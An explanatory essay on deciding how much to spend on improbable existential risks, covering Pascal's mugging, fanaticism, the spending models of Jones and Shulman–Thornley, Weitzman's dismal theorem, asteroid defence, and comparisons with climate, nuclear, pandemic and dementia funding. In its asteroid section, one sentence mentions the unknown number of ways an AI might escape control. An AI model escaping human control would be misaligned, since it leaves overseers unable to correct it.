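Yudkowsky objected that such a penalty could force people to reject a theory despite overwhelming evidence for it. It would also force a strange conclusion about humanity's future. Calendars and fossils show that if humanity lasts a billion years, we live early in its history. The foundation would therefore have to conclude, from little more than the date, that humanity probably won't last that long.

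A less ambitious reply to the mugger is that somebody else might reward Pascal just as lavishly for keeping his wallet. If he has no reason to think one reward is more likely than the other, the two cancel out. The expected benefit of defending against killer gerbils could cancel in the same way, since a laboratory that breeds gerbils to study the threat might create the first killers. This reply works only if the evidence is perfectly balanced. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a difference of one in a trillion between the two probabilities still amounts to 10,000 expected lives.

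### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Christian Tarsney, whose model of space settlement Thorstad used, argues that people may sometimes refuse long shots, but less often than Pinker would like. He starts with a very modest rule called stochastic dominance. Under this rule, one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching at least one.

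On its own, this rule doesn't settle which option the foundation should choose, because bed nets are more likely to save at least one life and the project is more likely to save billions. But the total value of the universe also depends on things the foundation can't affect, such as whether distant planets are full of happy creatures. Tarsney argues that when people account for their uncertainty about such things, the modest rule often requires them to take the long shot.

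Suppose the foundation's uncertainty about everything else follows a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has much fatter tails, with a scale of 20 billion lives. The bed nets are certain to add 20,000 lives to the total, which raises the chance of passing the midpoint of the curve by about 3 in 10 million. The project has a one-in-a-million chance of adding an enormous number of lives. Half the time, the total would otherwise have fallen short of the midpoint, so the project raises the chance of passing it by about 5 in 10 million. If the number it might add is large enough, the project also gives a better chance of passing every other level, and stochastic dominance makes it the better choice.

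For a Cauchy distribution, this works whenever the scale is at least the size of the sure good divided by the long shot's probability, which here is 20,000 ÷ 0.000001 = 20 billion. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks people are uncertain enough about the number of inhabited planets for this to work in a wide range of cases where the long shot has at least a one-in-a-billion chance, and probably for much smaller chances too. Below some such probability, people would be free to refuse the long shot.

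Wilkinson uses the same mathematics to argue against rejecting fanaticism. Suppose a woman is very uncertain about how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. Stochastic dominance may then require her to take a long shot today. But she knows that if she spent years excavating and learned exactly how good life there was, she would no longer think the long shot better, whatever the answer. Wilkinson calls this irrational and concludes that she should have accepted fanaticism from the start.

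She could also decide to count only the difference her own choice makes, and leave out the Indus Valley and the distant planets. Many donors would find that more natural, since they think of themselves as saving lives rather than adding to the total value of the universe. The background uncertainty would then be irrelevant, and she would be free to choose the bed nets. Tarsney's argument therefore has force mainly for people who already want to maximise that total value, though many of the people Pinker is criticising do.

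### What an undecided foundation can do

Wilkinson partly agrees with the unlimited-spending claim, because he thinks that if value has no ceiling, expected value requires people to give up any sure good for some tiny chance of a greater one. Pinker treats that consequence as a reason to reject the method, but Wilkinson accepts it. Cut-offs, ceilings and sceptical adjustments all support Pinker's rejection of gerbil defence. But their supporters have found ways to limit the reasoning without abandoning work on AI, so these methods don't support his suggestion that a person who worries about AI must also fund gerbil defence.

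Even a fanatic with a limited budget would fund the AI grant before the gerbil grant. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, an AI grant with a one-in-a-million chance of saving them has an expected value of 10 billion lives, while a gerbil grant with a one-in-100-billion chance has an expected value of 100,000. Yudkowsky, who regards the mugging as a fallacy, similarly says that people who work on existential risk shouldn't argue from tiny probabilities at all, because they have more promising ways to spend the money.

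The table applies the rules to four options. The first is the early AI grant from the previous section, which pays for the obvious experiments. The researcher costs $500,000, enough to buy bed nets that would save 100 lives. Each of the other options costs $100 million. All figures are illustrative.

| Rule, with 10¹⁶ lives at stake | Early AI grant (5 in a million) | AI grant (1 in a million) | One AI researcher (5 in a billion) | Gerbil defence (1 in 100 billion) |
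|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | Fund | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 10 million, each decision alone | Fund | Fund | Refuse | Refuse |
| The same cut-off, applied to the whole programme | Fund | Fund | Fund | Refuse |
| Ceiling of 1 trillion lives | Fund | Fund | Fund | Refuse |
| Ceiling of 10 billion lives | Fund | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Hanson's penalty | Fund | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

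In the table, "Fund" means that the option beats bed nets. The table leaves out Karnofsky's adjustment because its result depends on how good the evidence for each estimate is. A strict enough sceptic could refuse to fund any of the four options.

Beckstead and Thomas show that a foundation that can't choose between the rules, and averages them instead, will still reach the fanatic's conclusion. If it is 99% confident that value has a ceiling and 1% confident that value is unlimited, its average is also unlimited, because 1% of an unlimited quantity has no ceiling. Some large enough prize will then justify any gamble. This result assumes that uncertainty about values should be treated in the same way as uncertainty about facts, and the foundation can reject that assumption.

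The foundation could instead act on whichever rule it finds most plausible. This prevents a rule it finds 1% plausible from determining the whole budget, but it also gives no weight to a rule it finds 49% plausible. Or the foundation could divide the $100 million in proportion to its confidence in each rule, so that the fanatical rule determines how at most $1 million is spent. The split is crude, and no single rule would recommend it, but it prevents one made-up number from determining where all the money goes.

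The foundation should probably choose its policy before anyone asks it for money, because a committee that has just heard a brilliant talk about 10⁵² lives is badly placed to judge whether it has made a mistake in its expected utilities. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Jeffrey Sanford Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for such mistakes in his own expected utilities. Pascal and his friend then discuss how far this can help him plan for future muggers.

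The foundation can also look for projects that don't depend on the answer. The early AI grant passes every rule in the table, including the two that the ordinary AI grant fails. If its 5-in-a-million estimate is right, it beats the bed nets even when only people now alive count, so the foundation can fund it without deciding how much value to place on the future.

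## Finding the point at which spending should stop

The early AI grant passes every rule the foundation considered, so the foundation can reasonably make it. But an advocate who has won one grant will soon ask for another, and Pinker feared that a funder who accepts the argument would not know when to refuse. Economists' standard answer is to keep spending on a problem until the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Under this rule, the size of a risk matters only insofar as it affects how much good the next dollar can do.

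### Why a large risk can have a small budget

In the foundation's imaginary AI safety programme, $10 billion cut a 5% risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. Suppose again that the first $1 billion does half the good and the last $5 billion only a tenth of the total. The table adds another $5 billion, which does a tenth as much good as the previous $5 billion. All the figures are illustrative.

| Spending | Cut in extinction risk | Risk that remains | People now alive saved per $100 million |
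|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 5 in 100,000 | 4.995% | 41,000 |
| Next $4 billion | 4 in 100,000 | 4.991% | 8,200 |
| Next $5 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 4.990% | 1,640 |
| Next $5 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.9899% | 164 |

Bed nets save 20,000 lives per $100 million. If only people now alive count, funders should stop spending on extinction risk after the first $1 billion, even though almost all of the 5% risk remains, because nobody knows how to reduce it further at a good price.

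With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, even the spending in the last row saves 200 million lives per $100 million, so funders should continue. But they still reach a stopping point if each further $5 billion achieves a tenth as much as the previous $5 billion. After about $30 billion in total, the next $100 million cuts the risk by only 2 in a trillion, and bed nets become just as good. Raising the stake by a factor of 10³⁶, to 10⁵² lives, raises the total only sevenfold, to about $210 billion, or roughly 0.2% of what the world produces in a year.

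This result depends on how quickly the returns fall. Suppose that, after the first $10 billion, each doubling of total spending halves what the next dollar achieves. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, funders should then keep spending until the total reaches about $1,000 trillion, more than the world produces in eight years. Even a finite stake can therefore justify spending that is unlimited for practical purposes. Nobody knows how quickly the returns to AI safety spending would fall at such sums.

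Even constant returns would not justify spending forever. If every $100 million removed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the 5% risk would be gone after $5 trillion. The alternatives also become more valuable as spending grows, because a society that has already given up less important things, such as holidays, must start giving up essentials such as hospitals. Spending would have no limit only if the next dollar always did more good than the best alternative, however much people had already sacrificed. That would be true if extinction were an infinite harm and every extra dollar had some chance of preventing it.

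Returns are likely to fall as spending rises. The researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley give an example in their paper *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is then 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first number, and a network that checks wastewater for new germs would halve the second. Either project alone would cut the overall risk by half a percentage point. Once one is running, the other would cut it by only a quarter of a point for the same money.

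### Jones's formula

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied the marginal rule to a whole economy. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and AI safety. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The best division is the one where the last dollar of consumption and the last dollar of safety are worth the same:

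u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the wellbeing that people get from one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is the amount by which one more dollar of safety spending lowers the risk of extinction. V is the value of the life people can look forward to if they survive, and β discounts it because it comes later. Jones rearranges this into a formula for s, the share of income that should go to safety:

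s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls, relative to its current level, when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01% is a plausible minimum. He sets the risk at 1% over the next two decades, well below the median estimates of AI researchers.

The value of life comes from the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they have paid $10 million to avoid one expected death. American agencies use roughly that figure. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth around 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives:

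0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones concludes that it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, on reducing the risk. The calculation gives no weight to future generations, so it uses none of the enormous numbers that Pinker objected to.

The 1.8% is not a true minimum, because effectiveness depends on how much people already spend. So Jones also solved a fuller version of the model. In his baseline case the risk is 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. He then changed one assumption at a time:

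| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

Finally, he ran ten million simulations with the inputs drawn at random from ranges he chose. The risk could be from zero to 2%, for instance, and the share of it that could be removed ranged from none to all. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, which is the basis for his claim that spending this much is worthwhile in most scenarios. In 33% of the runs it was zero.

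The runs of Jones's model in which optimal spending is zero help in judging Pinker's objection. They combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. With the other baseline values unchanged, a risk of 0.1% is already too small to justify any spending, so a far-fetched threat with a one-in-a-billion risk would not justify any either.

### How far to trust the answer

The value of life is the best supported of the three inputs, since economists can study what people pay for bicycle helmets and what extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. The risk comes from the disputed expert estimates. The effectiveness of spending has the weakest support, because Jones had no data on it and chose a wide range. His comparison with Covid doesn't show how effective spending on AI risk would be. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to fight a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, but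 he admits there is little sense that this was the right amount. They also knew that staying at home would slow the virus, while no one knows of an equally reliable measure against AI.

The baseline answer is also hard to reconcile with its starting assumption that a life is worth $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 to each person.

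The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in single years of consumption, but his spending covers ten years. Putting both in the same units is equivalent to dividing the risk by ten. His spending figure of 15.8% is then correct for a risk of 10%, and his 8.3% for a risk of 5%. For a risk of 1%, optimal spending is zero, as it would be in most of his simulations. The 1.8% in the simple formula becomes 1.8% of one year's GDP, spread over ten years.

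Jones's conclusion therefore holds for people who think there is a 5% or 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within about a decade. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are that high, but they also cover outcomes other than extinction and aren't limited to a single decade. For people who put the risk at 1%, the case for spending depends on whether the first dollars spent do more good than he assumes.

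In slides from August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward to justify" spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP. That is about $300 per American. At a value of $10 million per life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk by 3 in 100,000. Under his baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by only about 1 in 100,000. In the foundation's example, the first $1 billion lowers it by 5 in 100,000. The two assumptions about risk reduction per dollar differ by a factor of several hundred, and nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

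### A willingness to pay of 87.5%

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a much higher number in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). They calculate that a planner acting for humanity would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to avoid a 10% chance that AI kills everyone as soon as it takes control. With two separate risks of 1% each, the planner would still give up at least 10% of consumption.

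Growiec and Prettner ask a different question from Jones. They calculate the most that people should be willing to pay to remove the danger completely, without considering how well spending works. A patient with a 10% chance of dying might offer nearly all her savings for a certain cure, but that doesn't tell her how much to pay for a drug that probably does nothing. Their 87.5% figure is therefore an upper limit on what to pay for complete safety, which no available measure provides.

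The sacrifice is also smaller than it sounds. Growiec and Prettner assume that safe AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year. At that rate, consumption grows eightfold in about seven years, so people who permanently gave up seven-eighths of it would always be about seven years behind where they could have been. That would be very hard at first, but within a few decades they would be far richer than people are today.

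Growiec and Prettner's results are extremely sensitive to relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. With the same 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, they calculate how large a risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. The planner would accept a 45% risk if relative risk aversion is 1, a 0.28% risk if it is 1.5, and a risk of about 1 in 87,000 if it is 2. At the higher values, making rich people richer adds little benefit, so the planner accepts much less risk to everyone's life. The acceptable risk changes by a factor of about 40,000 within a range that economists regard as reasonable, so a funder should be wary of any single number from this model.

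### What a government could justify

Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, but they accept much of the objection about unlimited spending. They say the usual longtermist argument "overshoots". It implies that if the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should impose extreme burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in the risk. The government might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from dangerous research, or build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care, and voters would remove it from office.

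They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, with the same value of a statistical life that officials already use for road safety. Their programme for the United States would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and assume that the programme would lower the chance of one this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

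- Fewer than nine billion people will be alive, so a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. The programme therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

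The benefits exceed the costs by about 60%, even though Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values for almost every input. They think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The cut of 0.1 percentage points is still a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and say that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but isn't evidence for it. With their cautious values, the programme breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so a reader who thinks the true cut is half their estimate should reject the programme. With the less cautious life value and discount rate, its benefits would still easily exceed its costs.

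Most of the budget would go to pandemics, which are one of Pinker's documented problems. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for preventing and detecting pandemics, while nuclear risk and AI get about $10 billion each. They argue that the pandemic spending is worthwhile even if it only makes pandemics like Covid less frequent. By one estimate, Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost per year. But even if the whole programme's benefits exceed its costs, that doesn't prove the $10 billion for AI is well spent, because the other 97% could account for all the benefit.

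A government can also use cost-benefit analysis to decide when to stop spending. Shulman and Thornley imagine another project that costs $1 trillion and again lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should not pay for it alone but should join if enough other countries share the cost.

Shulman and Thornley set a limit even on spending that mainly benefits the distant future, such as shelters where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. They argue that a government should spend what its citizens are willing to contribute. If each American would give $5 a year, the annual budget would be $1.65 billion. They expect that spending far beyond such limits would reduce the risk only slightly more, because the best projects would already have funding.

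All this restrains governments because they answer to voters, not because longtermist reasoning contains a limit of its own. A private foundation doesn't answer to voters, so if its trustees accept the estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives and weight every possible outcome by its probability, they have no democratic reason to stop spending where the Department of Transportation would.

The Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026) is a lecture on the economics of extinction by Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister. Leigh starts by distinguishing extinction from an ordinary disaster. His formula for social welfare multiplies each year's wellbeing by a term that is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession lowers wellbeing for a few years, but extinction reduces the value of every later year to zero.

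Leigh argues that countries stop spending too early because they pay the full cost of their safety measures while the benefits go to everyone. Australia has about 27 million people, or one in 300 of the world's population. If its government counted only Australian lives, it would ignore more than 99% of the lives its spending might save. Companies that develop dangerous technology have a similar problem.

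He also objects to discounting future lives the way economists discount future income. At 5% a year, he points out, Christopher Columbus's life would be worth more than those of all eight billion people alive today. The same rate would shrink Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, spread evenly over a billion years, to the equivalent of about 200 million lives today. A high discount rate therefore prevents unlimited spending, but for a reason most people would find absurd.

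Leigh repeats Jones's results without questioning the arithmetic. He proposes no budget of his own, but suggests that a country of Australia's size should specialise in a few areas, such as biosecurity or testing AI. He also writes, "The lesson is not that every remote danger deserves an outsized response." Pinker would welcome that caution, but Leigh gives no test for identifying the dangers that do deserve one. Elsewhere he says that when a disaster would be final, uncertainty about its probability is a reason to give prevention more weight. Without some further limit, that principle would also favour the gerbil defence, because the probability of the disaster it guards against is extremely uncertain.

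### A theorem with no stopping point

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman's well-known "dismal theorem", proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), shows that a standard economic model can imply that unlimited sacrifice is justified. His example was global warming, another of Pinker's documented problems.

The theorem depends on fat tails. On a bell curve, probability falls very quickly as events become more extreme, as with height: almost nobody is 50% taller than average, and nobody is three times as tall. In a fat-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly, as with wealth, where a few people have a million times as much as the typical person. Weitzman defines a tail as fat if the probability of an extreme outcome approaches zero more slowly than exponentially.

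He argues that fat tails arise whenever people learn about a danger from limited experience. Suppose the damage from warming follows a bell curve, but scientists don't know how wide it is. They have to average over many possible curves, and the widest ones make extreme damage much more likely. More data narrow the range of plausible widths, but no finite amount can rule out the wide curves completely, because extreme disasters are too rare to appear in the record.

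Second, an extra dollar is worth more to someone who is poor. In the formulas economists normally use, its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. With a relative risk aversion of 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to a person whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its former level. The table combines this with an illustrative fat tail, in which each further tenfold fall in consumption is still a tenth as likely as the one before.

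| Consumption falls to | Probability | Value of an extra dollar, compared with today | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| A hundredth | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| A thousandth | 0.01% | 1 million | 100 |
| A ten-thousandth | 0.001% | 100 million | 1,000 |

The last column grows forever, so its sum is infinite, like the expected winnings in the St. Petersburg game. An extra dollar guaranteed to be available in the worst futures is then worth more than any number of dollars today. With a thin tail, the probabilities would eventually fall faster than the values rise, and the sum would be finite. Weitzman shows that with fat enough tails, the sum is infinite for any level of risk aversion that stays above zero.

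Weitzman didn't recommend spending everything. To get a finite answer, he added a quantity similar to the value of a statistical life, which measures how much consumption people would give up to lower the risk that civilisation ends. This limits how bad the worst outcome can be. In the table, the last column adds up to 11 if the worst outcome is a fall to a hundredth, and to 1,111 if it is a fall to a ten-thousandth. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on where one sets the limit, and he thought the right number was "presumably very big".

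In this model, the amount worth spending is finite because extinction is the worst possible outcome, and people can decide what they would pay to avoid it. The amount would be infinite if futures could keep getting worse without end.

Weitzman drew on 22 studies of how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and added an allowance for gases released by thawing soils. He estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and they now look too high, given the evidence that led Ord to lower his own estimate of the climate risk.

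William Nordhaus (2010), an economist at Yale, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the shape of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. He had already pointed out that if the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should give up a large part of its income to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. Nobody behaves this way or thinks they should. Nordhaus took this as evidence against the formula for utility, much as Pinker used his gerbils against expected value.

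Robert Pindyck of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar reply in 2011. He argued that it makes little sense to treat the value of an extra dollar as unlimited, and that limiting it removes the infinite result even if the tails are fat. He added that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one if it makes moderately severe outcomes more likely. In the same collection, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to the particular form he had given them.

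Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the infinite answer comes from an unrealistic assumption about utility. Much of Weitzman's case still holds, because an economist who plans only for the most likely amount of warming could leave out most of the expected damage. Their replies also make it hard to apply the unlimited-spending claim to AI alone. The best mathematical argument for unlimited spending came from work on climate change, and the limit that rules it out there would also rule it out for AI.

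### What asteroid defence costs

Governments spend money on at least one very improbable extinction risk, asteroid impacts. Ord put the chance that an asteroid causes an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a million. The spending has never come close to taking up NASA's whole budget. For 2025, the agency asked Congress for a little under $300 million for planetary defence, about 1% of its total request.

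The earliest money spent on finding asteroids did the most to reduce uncertainty about extinction. In 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, which are large enough to threaten civilisation. It reached this goal by about 2011, after years of spending only about $4 million annually on the search. None of the asteroids it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Finding an asteroid can show that it poses no threat, or give people decades to prepare. Leigh cites this work as an example of richer societies making themselves safer.

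Spending rose after that because Congress gave NASA a different target. In 2005 it gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of the asteroids wider than 140 metres, which could destroy a large city or a small country but not the human species. By 2025 NASA had found fewer than half of them. It is spending more than $1 billion on a space telescope to speed up the search. In 2022 it also crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, in a test that cost about $325 million and shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

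Ord's estimate of one in a million comes to 8,200 expected deaths a century among people now alive, or 82 a year. If $300 million a year removed that risk completely, the cost would be about $3.7 million per life saved. An American agency that values a life at $10 million should pay for that, but the foundation should buy bed nets, which save a life for $5,000. The real comparison is more complicated because most of the money now goes towards smaller asteroids. But even if the government and the foundation agreed on every fact about asteroids, they could stop spending at different points because they have different alternatives.

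Astronomers can also tell when they are nearly finished, since they can estimate how many large asteroids they have yet to find. AI safety researchers can't estimate what fraction of the ways an AI might escape control they have already dealt with, so it is much harder for them to show that the next dollar would achieve little.

In December 2024, a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide and big enough to devastate a city. By 18 February 2025, the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 had risen to 3.1%, the highest ever recorded for an object of that size. Space agencies began discussing how they might respond, but they didn't rush to build a spacecraft, because they had nearly eight years and a few more nights of observation cost very little. Within a week, the new measurements had lowered the chance to about 0.004%.

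## Comparing the same money and people on the documented problems

The foundation can stop spending on AI at the right point only if it knows what its next $100 million would do elsewhere. So far it has compared its AI grant only with bed nets, which aren't on Pinker's list of climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and Alzheimer's disease. The next dollar may do far more good on one of these problems than on another.

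### Five problems side by side

Dementia kills people every year, whereas a nuclear war may never happen. One way to compare them is to spread the expected deaths from a rare disaster evenly over the years in which it could strike.

Shulman and Thornley collect estimates for several such disasters. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, while Shulman and Thornley put it at around 3%. They assume the war would kill at least five billion people, mostly through famine, because smoke from burning cities could cool the Earth and ruin harvests for years. Some scientists doubt that the cooling would be so severe. A 3% chance of five billion deaths is 150 million expected deaths a century, or 1.5 million a year, and a 5% chance is 2.5 million a year.

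The estimate for engineered pandemics uses forecasts from the website Metaculus. Its users gave a 33% chance that the world's population will fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100 and, if that happens, a 23% chance that an engineered germ will be the cause. Multiplying the two gives a 7.6% chance of such an engineered pandemic, or at least 830,000 expected deaths a year. Natural pandemics would add to this. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that Covid caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

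The same method works for AI. The median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 forecasting tournament comes to about 400,000 expected deaths a year, and the median AI expert's estimate comes to about 3.2 million.

The money is harder to compare because each field counts it differently. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the world put about $2.06 trillion into climate projects in 2025. That total includes the full price of each low-carbon investment, even when the buyer expects to profit from it. Households alone spent about $330 billion in 2024 on things like electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels.

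At the other extreme, philanthropists give only about $30 million a year to nuclear security now that the MacArthur Foundation, once the field's largest donor, has withdrawn. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main donors to AI safety gave in 2025. The entries add up to about $570 million, but many are best guesses and a few grants may be counted twice. The list also leaves out safety spending by AI companies and governments.

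| Problem | Deaths a year | Money a year | People at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI | 0.4–3.2 million expected (2022 forecasting tournament) | $570 million from donors in 2025 (Manifund) | About 1,100 at AI safety organisations in 2025 |
| Climate change | 250,000 extra a year from 2030 to 2050, from hunger, malaria, diarrhoea and heat (WHO) | $2.06 trillion of investment in 2025 (Abraham and colleagues) | More than 16 million in renewable energy (International Renewable Energy Agency) |
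| Nuclear war | 1.5–2.5 million expected (Shulman and Thornley) | About $30 million from philanthropists | Perhaps 200 on that money, at $150,000 each |
| Pandemics | At least 0.8 million expected from engineered germs (Metaculus) | About $2.8 billion for three US programmes that develop, buy and stockpile medical supplies (Congress, 2025) | No reliable count |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | 1.8 million in 2021 (WHO) | About $3.9 billion for research (US National Institutes of Health) | No reliable count of researchers; nearly 12 million unpaid carers in the US |

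Several of these figures are uncertain. The count of AI safety staff leaves out many academics and Chinese groups but includes some people who work mostly on other things. Pandemic budgets are also unstable. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million.

Still, differences in counting can't explain the contrast between the columns. The largest figure for expected deaths is about 13 times the smallest, while the largest budget is nearly 70,000 times the smallest. Funders therefore did not simply allocate money in proportion to expected deaths.

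### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

People in effective altruism often choose between problems by asking how large each one is, how few resources it already has, and how easily extra resources would help. They call these scale, neglectedness and tractability. With the right definitions, the three multiply to give the good that the next dollar does:

- Scale: the good done by solving 1% of the problem
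- Tractability: the percentage of the problem that people would solve if spending rose by 1%
- Neglectedness: the percentage by which one more dollar raises spending

Tractability is close to what Jones called effectiveness. Neglectedness is easy to calculate once someone has settled on a budget. An extra $100 million would raise donors' spending on AI safety by 18%, the dementia research budget by 2.6%, and climate finance by 0.005%. If AI and climate change were equally large and tractable problems, the next dollar would do about 3,600 times as much good in AI safety as in climate finance.

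A large problem can be a poor place for more money. Suppose one town has 10,000 sick people and 1,000 doctors, and another has 100 sick people and no doctor. The first town's problem is a hundred times larger, but a new doctor would probably cure more people in the second.

A field can also stop being neglected quickly. Manifund expects the donors on its list to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than three times the 2025 total. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, plans to allocate $1 billion across all catastrophic risks, not only AI. If the whole $1.85 billion went to AI safety, another $100 million would raise spending by about 5% instead of 18%. The next dollar would then do less than a third as much good as a year earlier, unless the field had become better at using money. The field's staff also grew,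 from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025.

### Why neglect can mislead

A field may have little money because sensible people looked at it and left. Research into perpetual-motion machines, for example, is extremely neglected because it is hopeless. The MacArthur Foundation, the largest supporter of nuclear security work, left the field after a review found no clear path to its main goal. A donor who sees the remaining $30 million as an opportunity should at least find out why MacArthur saw the same situation as a reason to leave.

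But people also neglect problems for reasons unrelated to whether money would help. Nobody makes a profit by preventing a nuclear war, and a president gets few votes for preventing a pandemic. The search for large asteroids was neglected, though it cost little and turned out to be well worth the money. So the foundation can't learn much from a problem's small budget without knowing the reason for it.

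It would also be a mistake to dismiss a field because its total funding is large, since parts of it may still be neglected. Abraham and colleagues find that nearly 95% of the money spent on cutting emissions goes to energy, transport and buildings. In 2024 industry got $29 billion, farming, forestry and fisheries $21 billion, and waste $10 billion. Adapting to expected warming got $64 billion, or about 3% of all climate finance. Foreign public money for the least developed countries fell by 24% in a year. They argue that governments should leave mature technologies to private investors and move public money into the gaps. They also say that investors avoid some of these gaps because the business models are uncertain and the risks are high, so part of this neglect may be a reason for caution.

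Spending can make later spending more effective, contrary to the usual assumption that each dollar achieves less than the last. Between 2010 and 2024, the cost of electricity from solar panels fell by about 90%, and the cost of battery storage by 93%, partly because governments had paid for these technologies when they were expensive. A dollar spent on solar power in 2024 therefore bought about ten times as much electricity as it did in 2010.

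The result also depends on which budget goes into the formula. The foundation's $100 million would more than quadruple philanthropic spending on nuclear security. If the budget also includes the roughly $2.5 billion a year that the US government spends on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, the increase is about 4%. Including the more than $100 billion that nuclear-armed states spend on their arsenals, which they say prevent war, reduces the increase to 0.1%. For climate change, the $2.06 trillion is probably the wrong comparison, because a family that buys an electric car isn't doing the same job as a charity that campaigns for a carbon tax.

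### Which of the problems could end humanity

Pinker contrasted existential risks with documented problems, but two of the problems he named can also be existential risks. A funder who accepts the reasoning he attacked would therefore spend money on those two problems as well.

How much she would spend depends on how likely such a disaster would be to kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. On Ord's figures, about one in 50 full-scale nuclear wars would do so. Engineered pandemics seem more likely to. In a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes, the median participant gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100 and a 2% chance that one would kill everyone. Those estimates imply that about one in five engineered pandemics of that size would kill everyone.

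Even so, this funder wouldn't back the same pandemic work as a doctor who aims to save patients. The funder would care mostly about germs that could kill everyone, and hardly at all about an ordinary flu season that kills a few hundred thousand people. The diversion claim can therefore come up again within one of Pinker's own fields, because work on the worst imaginable pandemic could draw money and talent away from current diseases.

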